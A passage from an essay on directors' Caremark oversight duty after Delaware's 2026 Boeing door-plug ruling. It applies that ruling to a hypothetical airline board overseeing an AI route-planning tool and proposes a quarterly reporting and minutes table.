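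Many of the reports dealt with what Zurn considered business risks, such as inexperienced workers, defective parts from Spirit and the repairs those parts required. All three contributed to the blowout. But directors may use their judgement about business risks, though they may not let the company break the law. Other reports, such as those on loose objects left inside aircraft, concerned legal compliance but were unrelated to the missing bolts.

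The board also knew that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The 2023 compliance report stated that management's efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn saw no bad faith, because management was still investigating the causes and training staff. That may be legally right, but a good board would have set a deadline for improvement and decided what to do if management missed it.

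The ruling is least satisfying on the records of removed parts, since a missing record was one reason nobody noticed the bolts were gone. The board's compliance reports mentioned letters and formal actions from the FAA, but the stockholders could not show that directors knew what these were about. If the reports had included the subject, the stockholders could have pointed to a warning much more closely related to the accident. A vague report can therefore protect directors from liability better than a precise one. The first branch of the duty prevents directors from avoiding reports entirely, but the law gives them little reason to ask for details.

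The stockholders also claimed that the board had set production targets the factories could not meet safely. Zurn pointed out that Boeing had delayed several production increases when problems arose.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as reducing directors' exposure, while Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) treats it as a restatement of long-standing law. Both articles come from law firms that advise companies, and *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, comes from the firm that defended Boeing's directors. The two rulings are consistent, because Zurn applied the same test to boards that had received very different information. But the second makes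 it harder to treat routine reports as red flags.

The dismissal may not be final. Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*, reported on 18 November that three state pension plans had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the suit. Zurn recently joined that court but would presumably not help review her own decision.

### An airline board that hears only about fuel

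Suppose a Delaware airline uses an AI tool to recommend routes to its dispatchers, and the board sees only a quarterly slide about it showing 300,000 gallons of fuel saved. A bad recommendation then leads an aircraft into a severe storm, passengers are hurt, and stockholders sue.

If the board has a safety committee that receives regular reports from the SMS, the claim would probably fail. The reports have a gap, but the directors tried to set up a system and did not ignore any warning they were shown. If the board has no such committee and hears about safety only when managers bring it up, the airline looks much more like Boeing before the crashes. The slide would then help the stockholders, because it would show that management passed on good news about the tool without the rest.

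Suppose the safety committee does receive a report on the tool, showing that dispatchers caught only 20 of 50 deliberately flawed routes in tests with simulated storms. Under the 2026 ruling, the directors could probably treat this as a business risk as long as managers were working on it. That changes if the report also shows that the airline never carried out the risk assessment that Part 5 requires for a new system, because this is a breach of a legal duty concerning the tool involved in the accident. Directors who read the report and did nothing would be at serious risk of liability under the second branch. The stockholders would still have to show that the missing assessment was connected to the injuries, for example because it would have led the airline to restrict the tool's use in storms.

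These are predictions, and a judge might disagree. But they show that the fuel slide is a bigger problem for safety than for the directors' legal position. A board with a good committee but no information about the tool would probably win in court, yet it still wouldn't know whether dispatchers could catch the tool's mistakes.

### What a board should receive and record

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, make sure problems reach the right level and get fixed, and keep records as they go. Those records matter because stockholders often have little else to rely on at the start of a case. In the door-plug suit, Zurn allowed the plaintiffs to use only the books and records that Delaware law entitles stockholders to request, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery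 to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) recommends documenting safety oversight in a form the company can produce when stockholders make such a request.

For an AI tool that can affect safety, a page or two each quarter would be enough:

| Subject | What the board receives | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fuel saved, next to the share of flawed routes that dispatchers catch on busy days | Directors' questions and the answers |
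| Legal compliance | The date of the risk assessment, who signed it, and the subject of any letter from the regulator | Who must resolve each problem, and by when |
| Open problems | How long each has lasted and whether the figures are improving | The decision to continue, restrict or stop using the tool, with reasons |
| Staff concerns | A summary from the head of safety, delivered in person | What the board asked management to do about them |
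| Serious events | A report within 24 hours, under criteria set in advance | When directors met and what they decided |

The head of safety should be able to speak to directors without the accountable executive in the room. Boeing's board heard about the Lion Air crash mainly from its chief executive, who blamed the airline's crew and maintenance in his messages. An accountable executive who is confident in a tool may, in good faith, give directors too favourable a picture.

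A director who receives 300 pages before each meeting can easily miss the one line about storm tests. The board could ask for the three most serious unresolved problems on the first page, including any that management believes it has under control. For the tests in the example, useful minutes would record that dispatchers caught 20 of 50 flawed routes, that the board restricted the tool to good weather, and that the head of safety would present new results in eight weeks. Minutes that record only that "the board noted the report" would show that directors had received a warning, but not that they acted on it.

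### What the duty leaves out

The Caremark duty protects the company. The $237.5 million went to Boeing, and the families of the people who died had to seek compensation in other ways. An injured passenger, or a dispatcher blamed for a tool's mistake, cannot bring this kind of claim unless they own stock in the company.

It also applies only to Delaware companies. Skadden notes that other US states have been trying to persuade companies to move their legal home by arguing that Delaware is not friendly enough to directors. Outside the United States, company law and the powers of regulators and prosecutors differ. India's DGCA could penalise IndiGo's managers, and the Swiss court could convict Skyguide's, without applying Delaware's bad-faith test.

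Even in the United States, directors who win an oversight case can still face other claims. A federal court has allowed separate claims to proceed alleging that Boeing's directors were involved in misleading statements to investors about safety oversight. An airline board should therefore have seen evidence that its AI tools are safe before telling investors that they are.

Directors can meet their duty to monitor safety while safety remains poor. After the door-plug blowout, FAA auditors alleged 97 violations of the agency's requirements, and the FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. The NTSB attributed the accident to production failures that reflected "systemic nonconformance issues". The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement it made after the crashes, although a federal judge found it unclear how. All this happened while the board was discussing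 safety at every meeting. Zurn asked whether the directors had acted in bad faith, and their full agendas and regular reports were good evidence that they had not. To find out whether the aircraft were being built properly, directors would have had to ask whether the defects in those reports were becoming less common.
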